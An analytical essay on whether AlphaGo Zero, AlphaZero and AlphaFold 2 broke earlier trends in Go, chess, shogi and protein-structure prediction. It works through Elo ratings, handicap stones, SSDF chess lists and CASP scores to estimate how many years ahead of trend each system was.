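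| Program | Date | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Gain in stones (230 points each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.4 |

DeepMind also rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search, having it play the move it gave the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to that of AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 graphics chips.

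### Christiano's arithmetic

In the September 2021 debate, Christiano first put the best system about eight stones above AlphaGo Fan and seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to computing, which left a lead of about six years. He thought DeepMind's way of rating its programs slightly exaggerated the lead, so he granted that the system was "like 5 years" ahead of the nearest competition.

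Yudkowsky was surprised that there was room for eight stones above AlphaGo. He said he would not have been shocked to hear that even perfect play could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones. Christiano then redid the sum in Elo and found that he had understated the gap:

3,200 points gained since 2012 / 200 points a year = 16 years of progress

16 years of progress − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead

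11 − at least 2 for faster hardware during play = at most 9 years ahead

He also wanted to subtract something for inflated ratings, and said the result "sounds more like 7-9 years ahead". In a later addition to the same message, he wrote that his overall best guess was probably ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He didn't break down how he got to ten. It is more than his deductions allow, so he must have decided that they were too large or that the starting gap was too small.

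This calculation is about AlphaGo Zero, although Christiano called the program AlphaZero throughout. He linked to the AlphaGo Zero paper, and his figures match the ratings in it.

### Checking the figures

Christiano's starting gap of 3,200 points was probably too small. It looks like it came from subtracting Crazy Stone's rating from AlphaGo Zero's, which gives 3,256. But DeepMind's tournament used the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so those points took two years to gain, not five. Starting from a real 2012 program, which was about one stone weaker, would keep the five years but add 230 points. Either correction increases the lead.

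His pace of 200 points a year is slightly slower than one stone (230 points) a year. That small difference adds up to about two years because the gain is so large.

Handicap stones provide another check that doesn't rely on Elo. According to Okun, Silver also told the Wuzhen summit that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Adding the seven stones between AlphaGo Lee and the older programs gives ten, while the ratings imply nearly 13. If AlphaGo Zero's margin over Master is worth another 1.4 stones, the total is 11.4.

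| Calculation | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's figures | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| The same gain at 230 points a year | 13.9 | 5 | 8.9 |
| From Crazy Stone (2015) at 200 points a year | 16.3 | 2 | 14.3 |
| From a 2012 program one stone weaker, at 200 points a year | 17.4 | 5 | 12.4 |
| From the programs of 2015, mostly in handicap stones | 11.4 | 2 | 9.4 |

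None of these figures adjusts for hardware. Christiano's two years come to 400 points, or about four doublings of computing power at the old rate of roughly 100 points per doubling. AlphaGo Zero's four chips could do far more than 16 times the arithmetic of the processors that ran Crazy Stone, so "at least 2" is fair. However, those chips are built for neural networks and would have done little for Crazy Stone, which had none. Hardware also doesn't easily explain the strength of the network playing without search. It evaluates one position per move, which takes very little computing, yet it was almost five stones stronger than Crazy Stone running for five seconds on 32 processors.

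Hardware doesn't explain the progress from one version of AlphaGo to the next either. Okun reports that Master needed a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation during play. The deduction also leaves out the much larger amount of computing DeepMind used for training.

Subtracting two years from every row leaves a range of about seven to twelve years, with the estimate from handicap stones near the bottom. Christiano's estimate of ten years is reasonable. Ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, so whether AlphaGo Zero counts as one depends on corrections that nobody can estimate to within a year or two.

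The ten-year lead covers the whole series of programs that began with AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Zero's improvement over Master, the previous record holder, equaled about 1.6 years of progress at the earlier rate and came nine months later. Measured from Master, AlphaGo Zero would therefore be less than a year ahead.

### How far to trust ratings above human level

An Elo rating is reliable only if strength against one opponent carries over to others. In games between related programs it may not, and this may have affected AlphaGo Lee's rating. The error can also build up over several versions. Suppose B beats A 76% of the time, a 200-point lead, but mainly by exploiting one of A's habits. C does the same to B, and so on for five steps in all. The last program would be rated 1,000 points above A, which implies that it would beat any opponent of A's strength 99.7% of the time. But an opponent without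 those habits might find it only slightly harder to beat than A.

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". But those games tie the scale to human players only up to AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739. The remaining 1,446 points come from games between versions of AlphaGo, in the range where Christiano suspected inflation.

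Master's 60–0 record against professionals is impressive, but it gives only a rough lower bound on Master's strength. A program that wins 95% of its games has about a one in twenty chance of winning 60 in a row, so Master was probably at least 500 points stronger than its opponents. Its rating put it more than 1,300 points above Lee Sedol, and an unbeaten record isn't enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth. Similarly, the three-day version's 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee supports, by itself, a lead of at least 600 points.

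The handicap games suggest that the ratings are somewhat inflated. Master's 1,119-point lead over AlphaGo Lee converts to 4.9 stones, but DeepMind measured a gap of three. The rating may still be accurate if a stone is worth more points at that level than the conversion assumes. But even three stones may overstate the gap. Professionals at the summit suggested that AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead, so a version that starts with extra stones may waste part of its advantage and need more stones than a human player would.

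Programs from outside DeepMind offer a more independent test. Within days of the AlphaGo Zero paper's publication, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program based on it. Facebook built another, called ELF OpenGo. KataGo later beat Leela Zero and overtook ELF, using about a fiftieth of ELF's computing according to Wu. KataGo had not trained on games against either program, so the strength gained from self-play carries over to opponents from other projects. Superhuman Go was therefore not an artifact of DeepMind rating its programs against each other. But all these programs learned by nearly the same method, so they could all have the same blind spots.

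Researchers later found blind spots of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. An adversarial policy is a program that researchers train only to beat one particular opponent. It doesn't need to be good at Go in general, as long as it can steer the game into positions that the opponent misjudges. The attacks succeeded even though KataGo already had protection against some known weaknesses of neural-network Go programs, and its latest networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics chip.

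No single Elo rating can describe the strength of an opponent like this, which can beat a program that beats all the professionals and still lose to players far below them. A rating of 5,185 predicts results against the kinds of opponents that took part in the rating games, but it is of little use for predicting the worst result a hostile opponent could force. This is not a reason to reduce Christiano's ten years, because the trend before 2015 also came from ordinary games. But it does make the last thousand points a weaker guide to general ability at Go than the first thousand.

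### Why the first AlphaGo was the bigger shock

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AlphaGo Zero had shocked him less than the first AlphaGo, even though it was much further ahead of the old trend, because "it was precedented by then". Most of his surprise at the first AlphaGo had come from the news that it had beaten Fan Hui, and relatively little from the match against Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo Zero did show him something new, "the end of game programming and not just the end of Go".

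Christiano's figure compares AlphaGo Zero with the pace of programs before 2015, and AlphaGo Zero was roughly a decade ahead of that trend. How surprised people were, though, depends on what they knew just beforehand, and by October 2017 anyone following the field had seen DeepMind's more recent progress. Its programs had gained about 1,700 points in the 15 months from AlphaGo Fan to Master. At that rate, they would have gained another 1,000 by the time AlphaGo Zero appeared. AlphaGo Zero fell well short of that, gaining 327.

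Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero's later achievement "may have been larger in an important sense". Soon after it came out, he had stressed that it discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. The ratings barely reflect this difference, because Master started from human games and was nearly as strong. But AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules, whereas a program that needs human games can work only where people have already played many good ones.

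## Did the same method break the trend in chess?

By Elo rating, AlphaZero was only slightly ahead of the trend in chess. It beat Stockfish by 50 to 100 points, which is one or two years of progress at the average pace since the 1980s, and that version of Stockfish was about a year old. AlphaGo Zero, using nearly the same algorithm, was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go. Programmers had worked steadily on chess for decades, so the contrast fits Christiano's view that progress jumps more in neglected fields. However, strong chess programs draw most of their games, and draws shrink rating gaps. If draws are excluded, AlphaZero's lead in chess looks at least as large as its lead in shogi.

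In the September 2021 debate, Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he thought the graph of chess engines' strength over time looked like, and whether neural networks caused a noticeable jump. Yudkowsky guessed that the line steepened for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, then levelled off, then jumped for DeepMind's programs. He didn't think he had strong opinions about the chess trend, and couldn't remember anyone saying it was breaking upwards. The next day, Christiano posted the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). Christiano didn't know the effect of neural networks either. He thought the last point on the graph came from the first engine to use a neural network for evaluation, and he wanted to see another point after programmers had refined the networks.

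### Forty years of chess ratings

Until the end of 2023, the SSDF rated chess programs by playing them against one another on standard computers at tournament speed. Its top rating rose by an average of 54 points a year between 1984 and 2020, but the pace varied a lot.

| Period | Gain in the top rating | Points per year | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1984–2007 | 1,304 | 57 | Several hardware upgrades |
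| 2007–2008 | 303 | 303 | Rybka 3 and a hardware upgrade |
| 2008–2016 | 128 | 16 | Same hardware throughout |
| 2016–2019 | 163 | 54 | Hardware upgrade in 2017 |
| 2019–2020 | 44 | 44 | Stockfish's first neural network |
| 2020–2023 | 13 | 4 | Leela Chess Zero, on a graphics card |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in this record up to 2018. The largest jump was four years, in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka arrived just as the SSDF moved to faster computers. The average program on the list gained 120 points then, presumably from the hardware. That leaves about 180 points for Rybka, or three years of progress in one year. So a program with a conventional design could get about two years ahead of the trend, even in a field as competitive as chess.

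Deep Blue isn't on the graph because the SSDF never tested it. The top SSDF rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. So if Deep Blue was as strong as Kasparov in 1997, it was about nine years ahead of programs on ordinary computers. One six-game match can't establish that it was that strong, but a graph that included computers of any size might well show the bump Yudkowsky guessed at.

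### AlphaZero's matches with Stockfish

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played judged positions with hand-written features, such as pawn structure and king safety. It multiplied each feature by a tuned weight and added up the results. To choose a move, it used alpha-beta search, which works through moves and replies but stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

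Before AlphaZero, neural-network evaluation and Monte Carlo tree search had each done poorly in chess. DeepChess, which learned to evaluate positions with a neural network, played at the level of a strong grandmaster, well below the best engines. Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were also much weaker than those that used alpha-beta search. Silver and colleagues suggest that the combination worked because Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations of many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search looks for the single best line, so one large error can decide the move, and a neural network sometimes evaluates a position very inaccurately. AlphaZero's change in technique was therefore much larger than its gain in rating, whereas Yudkowsky described the reverse for AlphaGo.

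Of AlphaZero's 28 wins in the 2017 match, 25 came with the white pieces. With 72 draws, its overall score was 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Critics objected that the conditions had held Stockfish back:

- Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones.
- Stockfish ran 64 parallel searches but had only one gigabyte of memory in which to store the positions it had already analysed.
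- DeepMind used Stockfish 8, although newer development versions existed, and gave it no library of prepared openings.
- The programs ran on different kinds of hardware. AlphaZero had four of Google's AI chips, which Stockfish could not use.

DeepMind answered most of these objections with a longer match, which it described a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018). Each engine had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could use more time on some moves than others. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the same number as in the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between engines. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57% equals a lead of 52 Elo points, about half its lead in the first match.

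AlphaZero also won matches against a Stockfish version from January 2018 and against one with a strong opening library. With the library, Stockfish finally won a substantial number of games as White, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a report on Chess.com. DeepMind had added randomness to AlphaZero's openings so that the games would not repeat, which made it lose some games and may partly explain Stockfish's wins. The objection about hardware can't be fully settled, because each program would be hopelessly slow on the other's machine. But AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so a modest adjustment for hardware would not have reversed the result.

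At the long-run pace of 54 points a year, AlphaZero's 52-point lead is about one year of progress. Stockfish 8 was about a year old, so AlphaZero was on trend. The 100-point lead from the first match would put it one year ahead. At the slower pace of 2008 to 2016, 16 points a year, the two leads would put it two and five years ahead. These estimates are rough because they apply the SSDF's pace to a match played on much more powerful machines, but all are well below the ten years that AlphaGo Zero reached.

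### Shogi, and the problem of draws

The best shogi programs used much the same design as chess programs but had only recently begun to beat human champions. In 2017, AlphaZero won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, that year's computer champion. In the rematch for the *Science* paper, it won 91.2% of games. This is a lead of about 400 rating points, which is between the leads in chess and Go. I can't convert it into years of progress because I know of no shogi rating record as long as the SSDF's.

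Draws may explain much of the order of the three games, since they are rare in shogi and impossible under the Go rules DeepMind used. In the 2021 forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Larry Kaufman, who worked on the chess engine Komodo, discusses a rating that counts only wins and losses. This rating gives very different results for chess when applied to AlphaZero's matches.

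| Match | Wins, draws, losses | Elo lead, draws as half a point | Elo lead, draws left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, 2017 | 28, 72, 0 | 100 | No finite value |
| Chess, 2018 | 155, 839, 6 | 52 | 565 |
| Shogi, 2017 | 90, 2, 8 | 402 | 420 |

The 565-point estimate depends on only six losses and could easily be off by 100 points. Still, AlphaZero won 96% of the decisive chess games, and on this scale its lead in chess is at least as large as in shogi.

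Dividing 565 by 54 overstates AlphaZero's lead, at ten years, because the earlier gains would also have been larger without draws. If a third of games between successive champions were drawn, excluding them would raise the usual 54 points a year to about 82 and put AlphaZero roughly six years ahead of trend. Nobody has recalculated the whole SSDF record this way, so the six-year figure only indicates how much the choice of scale matters.

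With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, AlphaZero still won 46% of its shogi games. In chess, it beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's time. This hints that its lead really was larger in shogi, though extra time may improve Elmo's play less than Stockfish's.

### Leela and Stockfish's own network

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the public ratings could change only when other people used its ideas. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by AlphaZero's method. Leela became one of the best engines but did not gain a large lead over the others. In 2020, Stockfish 11, which still judged positions with hand-written features, beat Leela in the Top Chess Engine Championship.

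Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", came from shogi programmers. A typical move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network and can run it quickly on an ordinary processor. The method was quite different from AlphaZero's. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, and the developers trained the network to reproduce the scores that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions. In 60,000 fast games, Stockfish with the network scored 63% against Stockfish without it, a gain of 93 points. In a second test, with more time and eight parallel searches, the gain was 89 points.

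The size of the jump between Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, depends on who measured it. Doggers reported an estimate of 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. In a forum discussion of engine ratings started by Uski (2021), *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, one reader found it "very weird" that the jump didn't show. Ed Schröder, a veteran chess programmer, then compared three independent rating lists. The gain was 116 points on one list, 95 on CEGT and only 43 on CCRL. Kaufman blamed CCRL's rating software, which he said effectively counts draws twice.

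On CEGT's list for engines using a single processor, the top rating rose by 46 points in 2019, 125 in 2020 and 55 in 2021. The 2020 gain would have taken nearly three years at the 2019 pace, so Stockfish 12 was just under two years ahead of trend, about as far ahead as Rybka was in 2008. On the SSDF list, however, the 2020 gain was below the long-run average.

Christiano was right to want another data point. Stockfish's developers trained the network for Stockfish 14, released in 2021, partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, so AlphaZero's method eventually helped Stockfish indirectly. They rated Stockfish 14 at least 400 Elo points above Stockfish 7, a top engine in 2016, or about 80 points a year. When they deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.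 The first network accounted for little more than a third of that gap, and the rest came gradually.

### The record up to 2026

The SSDF list nearly stopped rising after 2020. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Leela became the first engine to pass 3,600. Its rating of 3,610, after 297 games, was only 37 points above the top rating of 2020. Some of this flattening comes from the test itself, because long games between very strong engines are mostly draws, and Kaufman notes that Elo gains shrink as engines get more time.

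Stockfish has kept improving in its developers' own tests, with gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 in 2024, up to 46 more for Stockfish 18 in January 2026 and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19 later in 2026. That comes to at most 136 points in the three years since Stockfish 16, or about 45 a year. As with AlphaGo, matches between versions of the same program may overstate the newer version's improvement. In *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, Kaufman reported that rating differences between engines shrank by about a third when he measured them against Leela.

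The more sensitive lists show a bend in 2020, and progress was fast for about a year afterwards. Since then it has been no faster than the long-run average. There is no bend in 2017, when AlphaZero appeared.

### Does neglect explain the difference from Go?

The chess record is roughly what Christiano's explanation predicts. Stockfish's developers had already found most of the easy improvements, and they quickly adopted a better way of judging positions when one became available. No engine can stay far ahead for long in such a field. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts the top ten engines within 58 points of one another at Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Fan was about 1,200 points ahead of its nearest commercial rival.

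But chess differs from Go in other ways that would also produce a smaller jump. Chess engines may have been closer to their ceiling, since perfect play probably leads to a draw. This can't be the whole explanation, because the top rating on CEGT's single-processor list rose by another 226 points between 2018 and 2021, several times AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8. Draws also compress the rating scale, which is a more serious problem for the comparison and could account for much of the apparent difference between the games.

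Conventional methods also worked much better in chess than in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, points out that hand-written rules for judging positions succeeded in chess and shogi, but nobody could find good ones for Go. A learned evaluation therefore had more to add in Go, however many people had worked on the game. This is a problem for the explanation that Go had been neglected, because a larger effort in the 1990s might have produced many more hand-written Go programs without making them much stronger.

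DeepMind's network also suited Go better than chess. It applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board, and in Go a group of stones follows the same rules wherever it stands. In chess, pawns move in only one direction and queens can cross the board in a single move. For these reasons, Silver and colleagues considered chess and shogi "arguably, less innately suited" to this kind of network.

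DeepMind did not push AlphaZero as far in chess as it had pushed AlphaGo Zero in Go. The chess version trained for nine hours, compared with 40 days for the strongest AlphaGo Zero, although it had far more chips generating games. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that DeepMind was aiming for generality rather than raw strength, because chess was "solved to the point of being uninteresting". A team that wanted the strongest possible chess engine might have produced a larger jump with the same method.

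The comparison therefore supports Christiano, but only weakly. It is unusual and valuable because it holds the algorithm nearly constant, but earlier investment is only one of several things that differed between Go and chess. Shogi doesn't isolate the effect of investment either. Its programs were less mature than chess programs, as the neglect explanation requires, but far fewer shogi games end in draws.

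## Was AlphaFold 2 a jump in predicting protein structures?

AlphaFold 2 was a jump by most reasonable baselines. On the hardest proteins at CASP, the best score rose from about 60 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. The 2020 score was roughly eight years ahead of the trend from before DeepMind entered the field, but only two or three years ahead if the trend includes the first AlphaFold, which had already sped up progress. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had built his own prediction system, had not expected such accuracy until the late 2020s.

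### Why related sequences reveal a protein's shape

A protein folds because its amino acids attract and repel one another, so one way to predict its shape is to simulate those forces. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) explains that this has proved difficult even for medium-sized proteins, because the simulations need too much computing and the physical models are not accurate enough. Looking for clues in proteins' evolutionary history has been more successful.

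Related proteins in different species usually have nearly the same shape, even when many of their amino acids differ. Suppose a protein's 12th and 87th amino acids sit next to each other in the folded chain, and opposite electric charges hold them together. If a mutation reverses the charge of the 12th, the two repel and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that reverses the charge of the 87th repairs the damage. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program that compares thousands of related sequences can find such pairs and infer that they touch, without simulating any forces.

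The program arranges the sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each relative and one column for each position in the chain. A chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of columns to compare. Some columns vary together only because both positions touch a third, and when there are few relatives, many others do so by chance.

According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), attempts in the 1990s used overly simple statistics and failed, and methods that worked appeared only around 2011. These methods predicted which pairs of amino acids were in contact, usually meaning within 8 angstroms of each other, and a separate program then looked for a shape that fitted those contacts. Around 2016, Jinbo Xu's group began using deep neural networks of the kind developed for image recognition. These networks processed all the correlations together, so evidence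 about one pair could improve predictions about others.

The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered at CASP in 2018, predicted distances instead of contacts. For each pair of amino acids, it assigned a probability to each range of distances. It turned these probabilities into a function that was lowest when all the distances were likely, then adjusted the chain step by step to reduce its value. Xu's group had independently started predicting distances too, but used only the most likely distance for each pair.

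### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for relatives of the new protein and building the alignment. If laboratories have measured the structures of any close relatives, it also uses a few of those structures. The network then works with two tables, the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. Each entry stores the network's estimate of how the two amino acids lie relative to each other.

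Both tables pass through 48 blocks of a module that DeepMind named the Evoformer. In each block, the network compares the columns of the alignment across all the sequences and adds the results to the table of pairs. The table of pairs also affects how the network processes the sequences. If that table already indicates that positions 12 and 87 are close, the network can give more weight to position 87 when it processes position 12. Earlier systems calculated the correlations once, at the start, and could not reprocess the sequences using an improved estimate of the structure.

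The Evoformer also makes the entries in the table of pairs more consistent with one another. If amino acids A and B are 5 angstroms apart, and B and C are 6 angstroms apart, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 angstroms apart. The network therefore updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both amino acids to a third, for every possible third amino acid.

A second module, the structure module, turns the result into positions in space. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly moves and rotates them. It can break the chain to correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone, and estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

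AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back into the network, running the whole process four times in all. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the structure the network predicted after each of the 192 blocks. For some proteins, the network found the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein with few known relatives, it rearranged the structure several times and needed almost all the blocks.

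During training, the network learns from errors in the final structure as well as errors in the distances. Distances alone can't distinguish a shape from its mirror image, because both have the same internal distances. DeepMind's error measure compares predicted and true atom positions relative to the position and orientation of each amino acid, so a mirror image counts as wrong. DeepMind also hides or changes some amino acids in the alignment and trains the network to recover the originals, a technique borrowed from language models.

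DeepMind also used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 sequences, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. It then trained a new network on examples that were three quarters these predictions and one quarter measured structures. This considerably improved accuracy without any new laboratory work.

AlphaFold 2 still depends on having enough related proteins to compare. Its accuracy falls sharply with fewer than about 30, and having more than 100 adds little. Two of its databases include sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater. Removing either one lowered the average CASP score by less than a point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. DeepMind had made one of the two public, and several competing teams used it, so better data can explain little of AlphaFold 2's lead.

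### Old and new ideas

Most of AlphaFold 2's components had precedents. Other groups had developed methods that used deep networks and the sequences and known structures of related proteins. AlQuraishi and a group that included John Ingraham had each built networks that learned directly from errors in the final structure, but neither system could compete with the best conventional ones. Attention, a mechanism that determines which parts of its input a network uses, came from language processing. Researchers had also recently designed networks whose output rotates with the input molecule.

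The main novelty was the way AlphaFold 2 combined these ideas. Just after the results came out, AlQuraishi guessed in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that the most important change was to work repeatedly with the sequences themselves instead of a statistical summary of them, though he knew of simpler precedents even for this. The updates through a third amino acid and the version of attention in the structure module were also new. When Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time, they found that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. So no single discovery explains AlphaFold 2, but DeepMind had also switched to an entirely different design instead of just enlarging the 2018 system.

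### The record at CASP

GDT scores mean roughly the same thing from one round to the next. AlQuraishi explains that random predictions score about 20, and that a score of about 50 means the overall arrangement of the chain is right. The fold is accurate at 70, and above 90 even the small details are mostly correct.

| Year | Best results on the hardest proteins | Main development |
| --- | --- | --- |
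| 2002–2012 | Almost no progress | Better ways to find relatives with known structures, which helped mainly on easier proteins |
| 2014 | A slight rise | Contacts inferred from related sequences |
| 2016 | A substantial rise | The same approach, now with deep learning |
| 2018 | A little over 60 | The first AlphaFold |
| 2020 | 87 | AlphaFold 2 |

The improvement in 2014 was small because most of the hardest proteins had too few known relatives for the new methods to work well. Progress then sped up for two rounds before DeepMind entered, so the first AlphaFold did not end the plateau.

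AlphaFold 2 had little room to improve on easy proteins, because programs could already copy most of the structure from a close relative. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) puts the best scores on these proteins in earlier rounds at about 90. AlphaFold 2 raised this to about 95. Its largest gains were on proteins that resembled no known structure, where its median score was 87.0, compared with 92.4 across all the proteins. Easier proteins can't explain the rise, because those in 2020 were somewhat harder than in the previous few rounds.

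The group in second place, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, was far behind. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 angstroms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. Other groups got a higher GDT score than AlphaFold 2 on only four proteins. In 2018, AlphaFold had made the best prediction for about a third of the proteins. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) quotes CASP co-founder John Moult as saying that Baker's group came a "very distant second" even though it used some of DeepMind's ideas from 2018.

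Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that other groups had also improved, and in 2020 had overtaken the first AlphaFold. The 2020 round would still have set a record without DeepMind. Even the automatic servers, which have to return a prediction within 72 hours, were about as accurate as the best results of 2018.

Some of AlphaFold 2's remaining errors may have been errors in the laboratory structures. Three of the 2020 proteins had been measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which infers a structure from the way atoms respond to magnetic fields. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compares the predictions and the laboratory structures for these proteins with the raw measurements. In two of the three cases, AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the measurements at least as well as the laboratory structure did. A prediction can lose points where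 it is right and the laboratory structure is wrong, so the GDT scores probably understate AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

### How many years ahead?

AlQuraishi's 2018 essay implies a rough estimate of 6 points a year for how fast scores had been rising before AlphaFold 2. He thought that if progress continued at the pace set by AlphaFold, the average score on the hardest proteins would rise from 60 in 2018 to about 85 two rounds, or four years, later. At the same pace, the best score in 2016 would have been about 48.

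He also estimated that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016, which implies a pace of about 3.3 points a year before AlphaFold. For a longer baseline, *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions* gives a score of about 35 in 2006, which implies a pace of 1.3 points a year over the following decade.

| Starting point | Earlier pace (points per year) | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Years ahead |
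| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, score of 60 | 6, the pace set by AlphaFold | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2018, score of 60 | 3.3, from 2012 to 2016 | 8.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 2016, score of 48 | 3.3, from 2012 to 2016 | 11.8 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 2016, score of 48 | 1.3, from 2006 to 2016 | 30 | 4 | 26 |

These inputs are approximate because they mix averages, medians and a fitted trend line, and the 2006 score may cover a different class of protein. But an error of a few points would not change the pattern. Starting before AlphaFold gives an answer at least three times as large as starting after it and treating its pace as the new normal. AlphaFold 2 easily passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity with the slowest pace, but falls short with the other three.

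The estimates differ mainly because they use different paces of progress. Moving the starting point from 2018 back to 2016, without changing the pace, adds only 1.6 years, which is how far ahead of the trend the first AlphaFold was. The estimate in the top row is small because it assumes that gains as large as AlphaFold's would have continued, and one fast round is weak evidence for that. The estimate in the bottom row is too high because it averages in years of stagnation that had already ended. The estimates of six to eight years are the most reasonable of the four.

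These estimates may still be too low, because the calculation treats every point as equally hard to gain. Moving from 48 to 60 mostly means getting more of the overall fold right, while moving from 80 to 90 means placing small loops and side chains correctly. If the later points are harder to gain, they would have taken more years at the old pace.

### AlQuraishi's two assessments

AlQuraishi's writing is useful because he recorded some of his expectations before he knew the outcome. In 2018, he described AlphaFold's advance as "two CASPs in one" and called it an anomalous leap, but he pointed out that the gain between 2014 and 2016 had been about as large and had produced few headlines. In 2020, he wrote that the 2018 result had stayed within the usual expectations for academic progress, though at a faster rate.

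He also had a simple explanation for the double step. In 2018, Xu's group had better predictions of distances, while the second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, had a better program for folding the chain. The two groups worked separately. If somebody had combined their approaches, the field might have reached AlphaFold's level by 2020. On this account, DeepMind was about one round early, which agrees with the 1.6-year lead given above.

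In the same essay, AlQuraishi expected programs to get the overall fold right by about 2022, with a median score between 70 and 90. He doubted that AlphaFold's pace would continue without new ideas and suspected that some people had left the 2018 conference too optimistic. He did not write down when he thought programs would get all the details right, but in 2020 he recalled thinking it would take another ten years.

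When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to announce a solution, he assumed the median was around 80, the level he had forecast for 2022. The actual median was 92.4, and he wrote that he had never thought he would see science move so fast. He compared it to image recognition reaching its 2020 accuracy in 2012, when deep learning first proved successful in that field.

AlphaFold 2 arrived about eight years early compared with the ten years AlQuraishi remembered expecting. That is close to the middle estimates in the table, but the two methods are not fully independent because the table uses his figures for the pace of progress. A forecast recalled afterwards is also weaker evidence than one written down beforehand. His expectations for 2022 were quite accurate for everyone except DeepMind. He had expected the typical error to fall to 4 angstroms by then, and he judged the runner-up's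 2020 results to be roughly in line with that.

AlQuraishi's verdict is more convincing because he had reasons to play down the result. He worked on competing methods and wrote that AlphaFold 2 had made parts of his own research obsolete. His verdict covers only single protein chains, and only their final shape, not how they fold.

### RoseTTAFold

DeepMind's lead over the published state of the art did not last long. At the CASP conference in December 2020, DeepMind gave so little detail in its talk that AlQuraishi complained it barely resembled a methods talk. Yet in July 2021, on the same day DeepMind published its full method, Baker's group published RoseTTAFold, a system that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

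Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas they took from the talk:

- Start from the aligned sequences and not from statistics about them.
- Use attention, so that the network can connect distant parts of the chain.
- Pass information back and forth between the sequences and a table of distances.
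- Refine the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
- Train the whole network on errors in the final structure.

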